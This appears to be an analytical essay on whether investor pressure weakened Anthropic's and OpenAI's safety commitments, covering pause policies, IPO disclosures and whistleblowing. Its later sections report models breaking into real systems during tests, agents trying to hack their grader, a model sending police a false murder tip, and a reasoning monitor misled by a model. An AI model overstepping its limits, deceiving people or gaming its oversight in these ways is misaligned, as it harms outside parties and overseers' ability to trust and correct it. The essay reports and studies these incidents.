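But Anthropic could also have cut interruptions by 85% by making the same filter less sensitive. The filter might then catch only six or seven of the ten. Customers and anyone valuing the company would notice the same improvement either way. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests the safeguards caught before and after the update, and the percentages Anthropic announced don't include this.

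Some evidence favors the first explanation. Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, so a real loosening in biology would break one of its few remaining firm commitments. It was also testing its biological weapons filters heavily at the time. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around them, which Anthropic compared with the work of outside testers between April 20 and September 11. It completed that goal almost three months early. However, a company can get better at finding holes in a filter while also making the filter less sensitive.

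The September changes are weak evidence that investors influenced Anthropic's safeguards. The coming IPO gave Anthropic a reason to please customers, but so did the complaints. OpenAI was also preparing for its own listing when it warned users that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

### What the dates can prove

The table sets the main changes beside the most recent valuation of each company.

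| Date | Lab | What happened to the promise | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Promises to stop competing and help a safer project that is ahead | None, as a nonprofit |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Pledges 20% of its computing secured so far | About $29 billion |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Implies a pause in training if safeguards fall behind | About $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Keeps the pause but drops fixed tests | Around $18 billion |
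| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a competitor is careless | $300 billion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Keeps the pause but narrows a security standard | About $62 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the unilateral pause | $380 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gives its trustees a right to outside reviews | $380 billion |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrows the AI research threshold | $965 billion |

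Critics correctly point out that each time Anthropic loosened its commitments, its valuation was higher than the time before. But its valuation rose so steadily that this would be true of almost anything it did, including giving more power to its trustees. The labs' models, their contracts and the number of their competitors were also growing over the same years. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, though otherwise harsh about the company, does not claim that the valuation caused the policy change.

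The exact dates are also inconclusive. Anthropic closed its $30 billion Series G on February 12, 2026, and dropped its pause commitment 12 days later. If investors had insisted on the change, they would probably have wanted it before they paid. But the company was also three months away from a round more than twice as large.

The timing better fits a different pattern, in which both labs tended to change their rules when a model was about to trigger them. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in the month it first had to apply it, and dropped its commitment to pause two weeks after writing that it could barely rule out a model having reached the next threshold. OpenAI began the latest rewrite of its rules as Astra approached the critical level. Perhaps a lab discovers a rule's flaws only when it has to use it, but that is also when following the rule first means giving something up. Anthropic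 gave up almost nothing by promising in 2023 to pause, because none of its models was close to requiring it.

### Comparing the possible causes

Version 3.0 probably came out in the same week that the dispute with the Pentagon reached its peak by coincidence, though some observers suspected a connection. The dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Anthropic would most likely have given way on those if it had been trying to satisfy the government. The new policy deals with neither, and the company held its position on both. Its roadmap goals are also dated February 19, before the break with the government.

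The lack of regulation can't explain the change by itself, because there was no federal law on frontier AI in 2023 either. But Anthropic had expected that to change, hoping that governments would be helping to impose safeguards on everyone by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, and it no longer has that expectation. If the missing rules were the main cause, a lab should be willing to accept strict limits that also bind its competitors. Anthropic says it supports such limits, but a lab gives up little by supporting a law that hasn't passed, so this is only modest evidence that the missing rules were the main cause. California, New York and the European Union began to require labs to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic continues to publish one, but none of those laws made it keep the promise to pause.

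Anthropic's leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds about what a lone pause would achieve. In the new policy, they argue that it "could result in a world that is less safe" because the least careful developers would set the pace. The 2023 policy already reflected this concern by allowing for competitors who refused to follow. People who change their minds honestly should sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money, and Amodei has. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent progress had convinced him that labs must slow down, and Anthropic later delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks.

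But Amodei has not returned to the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It is hard to know how far money shaped these beliefs. Each of Anthropic's founders owns shares worth about $20 billion, and people accept an argument more easily when the alternative would cost them a lot of money.

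Competition explains the wording best. If competition were the main cause, labs would tie their remaining promises to what competitors do, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider (Firstpost). Labs that don't depend on funding rounds should behave the same way, and Google does. It wrote in its 2025 safety framework that whether it adopts some safeguards may depend on other developers doing the same.

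But Anthropic made the promise in 2023 even though it had competitors and was behind OpenAI. Competition became a stronger reason to drop the promise as Anthropic's models approached the point where the company might have to pause.

There is little direct evidence that investors caused the labs to weaken their pause commitments. No investor is known to have asked either lab to do so, and Google's similar language suggests that a lab can reach the same position without outside funding. Anthropic delayed training after it had listed on the stock market, when shareholders who disliked the delay could sell at once. That would have been an odd time to become more cautious if investor pressure were the main cause of the weaker commitments.

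Still, managers can respond to investors' wishes without being asked, because they know what the next round of investors will want to see. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." A leaked email from an investor would be strong evidence of pressure, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there was none.

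### Competition that investors pay for

Competition and investor pressure are hard to separate because a lead over competitors is a large part of what the labs offer investors. When Kaplan says that a lone pause would let competitors get ahead, an investor infers that it would reduce the value of the shares. Investors also paid for much of the computing that makes those competitors a threat.

The conflict is clearest in Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead. Keeping that promise would use up the lead its shareholders hope to profit from. The promise lapses when the lead is gone, so the most shareholders can lose is Anthropic's advantage over other labs. They could have lost far more under the 2023 version, which set no limit on how far Anthropic might fall behind.

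Google helps show that competition can weaken a commitment even when a lab doesn't depend on funding rounds. We have no equally good example of a lab that needs investors but has no serious competitors, so we can't tell how much investors alone would weaken a commitment. My best guess from the record is that competition was the main reason commitments weakened, and that the need to raise money made labs more afraid of falling behind.

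Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework should provide some further evidence. With well over $200 billion in cash after its listing, Anthropic needs new investors less than it ever has, while its competitors are just as close as before. If it again promises to stop under certain conditions regardless of what competitors do, the need for money probably mattered more than it has admitted. If every limit still depends on what other labs do, competition will look like the better explanation.

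## Cases where labs accepted a cost or asked all labs to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have turned down money for safety's sake. If so, the need for money doesn't always override safety. Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to serve its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

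A lab accepts a cost when it gives up revenue, speed or capital it could have had. A lab that lacks the chips to run a new model for everyone gives up little by withholding it. A costly act can also bring benefits, as when a carmaker's recall is expensive but reassures buyers. Such an act is still evidence, because managers usually have to accept the cost before they can be sure of the benefit, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they expected no benefit.

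| Act | What the lab gave up | For how long | How it may also have helped the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Federal business, and customers put off by the dispute | Still in court in late October | Popularity with consumers and staff |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April 2026 | Sales of its best model to most customers | About two months | Publicity, and a lower risk of a scandal before its listing |
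| OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing, September 2026 | Money from a public offering | Until 2027 at the earliest | Time to deal with other problems in private |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 | Speed | At least six weeks | Better relations with its critics |

### The withheld Mythos model

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos, a finished model, from all but a select group of customers, though many others would probably have paid for it. Those others waited about two months for Fable 5, a model of the same class, which the government then briefly suspended.

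Two months without Mythos may have cost Anthropic up to about $3.6 billion in sales. This estimate, based on the company's later results, assumes Mythos would have added revenue as fast as total revenue grew in the third quarter, the first full quarter in which customers could use Fable. The true figure is probably much lower, because one model would not have produced all of that growth and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone.

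Withholding Mythos doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its valuation more than doubled between February and May, when most customers still couldn't use the model. Fast-growing sales explain much of that rise, but critics suspect that the caution also attracts investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", promoting its products by telling people how dangerous they are. Investors who hear that a model is too good at breaking into software to be sold may conclude that its maker is ahead of competitors.

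The accusation explains why Anthropic announced Mythos better than it explains why the company delayed the release. Anthropic could have had most of the publicity by describing what Mythos could do and releasing it a week later. But it had another commercial reason to wait, because a wave of break-ins by people using Mythos just before the company filed to go public might have ruined the listing. A cautious investor might therefore have asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos, even though doing so was costly.

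### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic directly risked little money by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, less than two days of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, and Altman said the agreement included similar limits.

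The supply-chain label was potentially much more expensive, because it can stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In court papers in March, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was suing, so it had a reason to give a high estimate, and it later beat its revenue projection for the second quarter. But managers had to decide in February, before they could know that most customers would stay.

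The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment right to free speech, as Nolan reports. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late October.

Reuters reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were urging it to calm the dispute. The company kept both restrictions, and investors put in another $65 billion in May. This is direct evidence that a lab can keep its restrictions under pressure from investors, although the investors may have wanted a softer tone more than a change of terms.

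The refusal is weaker evidence about whether a lab would pause development. Anthropic limited what one customer could do with its models but kept training new ones and selling them to everyone else. It risked a lot of revenue, but it did not risk slowing its development. A lab could refuse a customer in this way and still be unwilling to let a competitor build a better model first.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

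On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO that year, citing safety. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first as concern grew over the pace of AI development. When Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June, Fortune (2026) had described the two companies as racing to go public.

OpenAI may have given up a lot by waiting to list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued that the first lab to list would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. Anthropic raised about seven times as much from its listing and the private sale to its partners as OpenAI had raised in its new private round by mid-November. Part of Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI may also depend on a listing.

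But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It was losing money, while Anthropic had just reported an operating profit, and investors would have compared the two. Models it was testing had recently broken into Hugging Face, and it would have had to explain the break-in in a prospectus while it was still rewriting its safety rules. Jesse Fried thought its unusual governance was making a listing difficult. SpaceX's shares had also fallen since its offering. OpenAI might well have delayed its listing past 2026 even if Altman had not been worried about safety.

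OpenAI could also wait because private investors were still willing to fund it. They valued the company almost 50% higher in November than in March, so the postponement evidently didn't put them off. If the company lists in early 2027, it will have given up only a few months' access to money from public investors.

Postponing a share sale doesn't slow training, but it could make a later slowdown easier, because a private company has no daily share price and doesn't have to publish quarterly results. If Altman expected that OpenAI might have to hold back models in the following months, it made sense not to sell shares on a forecast of rapid growth first. The decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety, but it is consistent with Altman's statement if he thought such a loss might be coming.

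### Asking everyone to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly proposed that all labs slow down together. Each lab would then lose time and some revenue but could keep its position relative to the others, whereas a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Within days of its confidential filing in June 2026, Anthropic suggested in a post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic made this conditional on other developers around the world agreeing and on someone being able to enforce the agreement. OpenAI also published a paper on a possible slowdown within days of its own filing. That month, Amodei also announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, which Anthropic intended to support with substantial money.

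Amodei made a more detailed case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, on the same weekend that Altman ruled out a listing. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months, similar agents with greater abilities could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

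Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behavior researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how to prevent both. He argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean giving labs time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

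His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

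Anthropic unilaterally adopted only the first step. The second needs government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei presented such coordination as a way for labs to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The first step, having evaluators watch and report, probably makes Anthropic less secretive and causes it some embarrassment, but it doesn't reduce sales or delay models.

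Employees as well as chief executives have asked for joint action. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. These employees, who would have to carry out a pause, seem much more willing to support one than OpenAI's staff were to support its board in 2023, though they didn't have to give up anything by signing.

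Anthropic presented the same position to investors in its S-1. In a passage quoted by Lansing, the company says it supports "industry-wide standards" on using AI to speed up AI development. It has also proposed working on them with the government and other labs, but warns that policymakers may never adopt the policies it supports. An investor who shared Mowshowitz's reading of the filing would have expected Anthropic to slow down only if its competitors did too.

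### The case for waiting for others

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put rough numbers on Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would let less careful labs take the lead. The commenter supposed that the development of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it quickly and a 60% chance if another lab does. Anthropic would then make the outcome worse for everyone if it stopped and the others didn't. The commenter therefore thinks Anthropic should call for all labs, including itself, to slow down, and should continue development until they do.

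The calculation depends on how Anthropic's presence affects the other labs. Amodei concedes that a leading company "also accelerates the field." If competition with Anthropic makes every lab hurry, Anthropic's own chance of success might fall from 80% to 60%, and then stopping would do no harm. Stopping might even help if it persuaded another lab or a government to act. But it would do more harm than calculated if Anthropic's safety research also makes its competitors' models safer.

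Any lab that considers itself the careful one can make the same argument. Memorandum, a newsletter, calls the reasoning coherent but says that every participant in every arms race has used it to explain why it couldn't stop. If Anthropic and OpenAI each believe the other is more reckless, neither will stop alone, even if both would prefer a slower race. This is a good reason to want an agreement, and it also makes a lab's belief in its own carefulness poor evidence that it should keep going.

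Another weakness of a promise to slow down if others do is that it requires nothing of a lab until the others agree. A lab could make such a promise in good faith, but it could also make one because it expects Congress to do nothing and China to refuse. It would then get credit for caution without delaying its training. The two remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have the same problem.

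A lab's efforts to bring about an agreement are better evidence of its intentions, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Lansing notes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker law. However, after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly promoting a federal bill that would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk of it killing more than 50 people. A lab that wanted strict limits on everyone would presumably have asked for a lower threshold.

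In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes these passages approvingly. Both positions would expose Anthropic to costs it could have lobbied to avoid.

### What Anthropic did alone in November

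In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He also announced steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It would also wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

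Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Acting alone, Anthropic will accept roughly a fifth of the delay it says it would accept if every competitor had to wait too. The difference is a rare direct measure of how much competition matters to a lab.

Anthropic gives up speed by delaying training. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that Anthropic will lose few sales at first because its current models remain available. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release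 of new advanced models, which could cost it revenue sooner.

Moving staff may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, because a team that has lost its best engineers will work more slowly on every later model. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

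Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if they can see its training schedule and publish their findings.

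Shareholders welcomed the announcement. The shares had dipped below the $83 IPO price the week before, according to Parekh. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to close at $106.45. The rise added about $260 billion to the company's value and is evidence against the view that investors punish caution.

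The rise may be partly unrelated to the delay. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which would have excited some investors. Others may have assumed that a model that needed so much extra security must be very good. The rise shows that investors will accept a short delay of six weeks by a company with plenty of cash, but they might react differently to a year without a new model.

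Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. The delay could help Anthropic keep employees who shared these concerns.

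Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay. If it decided before pricing the IPO on November 18, buyers might ask why they didn't hear of it until November 30. But after such a rise in the share price, few of them could show a loss.

### Karpf's criticism and the labs' answer

Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote, five days after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, because the government would make every lab adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

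Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators earning a fifth of that, with the same skills and working alongside its staff, would eventually apply to join the company. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with an interest in Anthropic's success. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

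Amodei answers the first charge with what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits and customers come to expect it, and other labs copy it. He says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. On this view, it doesn't matter that a rule suits Anthropic as long as it also makes other labs more careful. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay, as Karpf acknowledges, but praising a plan requires little of them.

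Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, which is less fair. In September, Amodei had called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other labs. ABC News reported that in November he asked for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organizations they license. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer choose its own examiners or send them away.

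Karpf's objection about the evaluators is harder to answer while no such law exists. He cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has at least published its findings, including its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That figure was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down, though its new shareholders may have welcomed it.

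## Sharing safety findings while raising capital

A lab can publish a worrying test result and continue training, so disclosure usually hurts it much less than a pause would. Anthropic and OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that they would share some information about risks, and raising money gives their managers reasons both to keep that promise and to break it. Disclosing a problem may lower the share price or be used against the company in a lawsuit. But a company that sells shares while hiding a serious problem risks a much bigger lawsuit later.

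### What a company may say before it lists

US law limits how a company may promote itself while it prepares to sell shares to the public, so that buyers rely on the prospectus instead of publicity. This "quiet period" starts before the company files anything publicly and, by convention, ends 25 days after the IPO. During it, a company may say little about the offering itself. In its June notice about its draft S-1, for example, Anthropic made no case for buying the shares and cited Rule 135, which permits such bare announcements.

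If a company says too much publicly before an offering, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

Most safety research falls outside these limits. Under another SEC rule, a private company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it has regularly given to customers and other people who aren't reading as investors. A lab that has always published test results can continue, though it has to be more careful about forecasts for its next model. A lab that has never published any would have a harder time starting while it raises capital, because the rule covers information the company has regularly released.

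Anthropic published a lot about its safety problems while the SEC was reviewing its draft. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in a fraction of its training runs. Labs try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic had also stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, when it flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further admissions from the company's August risk report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

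None of this was good publicity for a company about to sell shares. The quiet period evidently doesn't prevent a lab from publishing embarrassing findings, although managers who would rather not publish them can use it as a respectable excuse.

### When a risk has already happened

Managers who fear a lawsuit may prefer to keep a bad finding private, as Google's managers did in 2018. That March, staff discovered that a fault in the social network Google+ could have exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators' attention, and the company kept it secret. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed.

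The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault that October, and shareholders sued. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the main claims go ahead, reasoning that warning investors something could happen may mislead them if it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

The same court applied this reasoning to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands. Some courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in the Ninth Circuit.

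Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had these cases in mind. In a passage of the prospectus quoted by ABC News, the company says its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Writing only "may be circumvented" would have repeated Facebook's mistake of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

In another passage of its prospectus, which comes closer to being misleading, Anthropic warns that AI systems "could" take harmful actions independently and at scale, although its own models had already attacked real computers during tests. Each attack involved a single copy of a model, so harm "at scale" was arguably still hypothetical. Anthropic also disclosed the attacks elsewhere in the prospectus, which answers most of the objection that it described something that had already happened as only a possibility.

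### What a lab has to report

The rule against describing past events as hypothetical applies only when a company mentions the risk. Other rules require reports, but they would have covered very little of what Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Regulation FD, the SEC's fair-disclosure rule, bars a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts without also making it public. Before its listing, Anthropic could tell a large investor about a bad test result without telling the public. Now it would have to publish the result or get the investor to agree to keep it secret. The rule still lets a lab share findings with governments, other labs and outside evaluators. But managers can comply by telling nobody, so the rule does more to make disclosure fair than to increase it.

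Listed companies must also report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule concerns attacks on the company's own systems and does not address cases where its model breaks into someone else's.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, mostly requiring that someone has died or been hurt, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will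 publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

### The incidents behind Anthropic's filing

Anthropic made five notable incidents public in the three months before its S-1. In four of them, a model entered outsiders' computer systems.

| Model | What it did | First made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | July 30 |
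| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | July 30 |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped on realizing it was real | July 30 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | September 9 |
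| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | October 9 |

All four break-ins happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it had no internet access, but they had left a connection open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported at the time that the models seemed focused on finishing their assignments rather than pursuing goals of their own.

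Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

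The September assessment also reported that audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

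Anthropic described the four break-ins again in its S-1 on October 26. According to Mills, a model in one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. This is more detail than Anthropic gave in the summary it published in September. The company added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

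That reassurance repeats a finding from September almost word for word. But in Mills's account, investors got it without the results that made it less comforting, such as the failed audits and the monitor that the model's reasoning misled. A shareholder might call this a half-truth. The claim would be weak, since Anthropic had published those results on its website seven weeks earlier, but an investor who read only the prospectus would have missed them.

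Mills doesn't mention the false tip that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. On July 18, the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a form about an unsolved killing. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes its submission: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms.

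The tip probably wasn't material to investors, because the police system marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. It is more informative about Anthropic's monitoring. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had earlier scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access without finding it. Police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

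Nobody appears to have been hurt in any of the five incidents, so SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report them. Anthropic seems to have published most of this by choice, although it says OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted its search in July. Its managers also knew they would soon have to describe the break-ins in a prospectus, so secrecy was pointless. This is some evidence that preparing for a listing encourages openness.

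Disclosure rules can't make a company report a safety problem it hasn't found. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that Anthropic did not discover it until August. If the company had listed in the spring, it could have filed an honest prospectus that didn't mention the break-in.

### What employees may say

Employees often know about a problem before the public does, but speaking out could once cost OpenAI's departing staff a lot of money. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked them to promise never to criticize it and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed. The company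 dropped the terms, let former staff keep their shares and released most of them from the promise.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's other staff agreements. They said the company had required employees to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. SEC rules forbid anyone, including private companies, from hindering people from reporting possible securities violations. In January 2024, JPMorgan had paid $18 million over agreements that stopped some clients from making such reports.

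Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 a co-founder said the company had removed them from its standard agreement and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Employees now have more legal protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires large labs to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Anthropic's listing extended protection to many others, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they report it only to a manager.

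None of these laws lets an employee simply publish an internal test result. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, so people who leave a company, many of whom own shares in it, tend to disclose their judgment of it rather than its data.

### Staff warnings and the prospectus

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining work at OpenAI and then Anthropic. State of AI quotes him as saying that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he had stayed and complained, SB 53 might not have protected him, because he was a pretraining researcher.

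Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at above 10%. Many headlines left out his caveat that current models pose little risk and that his concern was future systems able to improve themselves. His estimate is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the chance far lower.

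State of AI identified a dilemma for the company's lawyers. If they described the danger as Hubinger had, they would give every future plaintiff a signed admission. If they played it down, a senior employee would be on record contradicting them. State of AI predicted that they would present the risk of extinction as regulatory trouble, damage to reputation and legal liability.

The prediction was about half right. Anthropic mentioned existential risk directly and acknowledged that people "within our organization" were concerned, but elsewhere it used the expected language. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that models may develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

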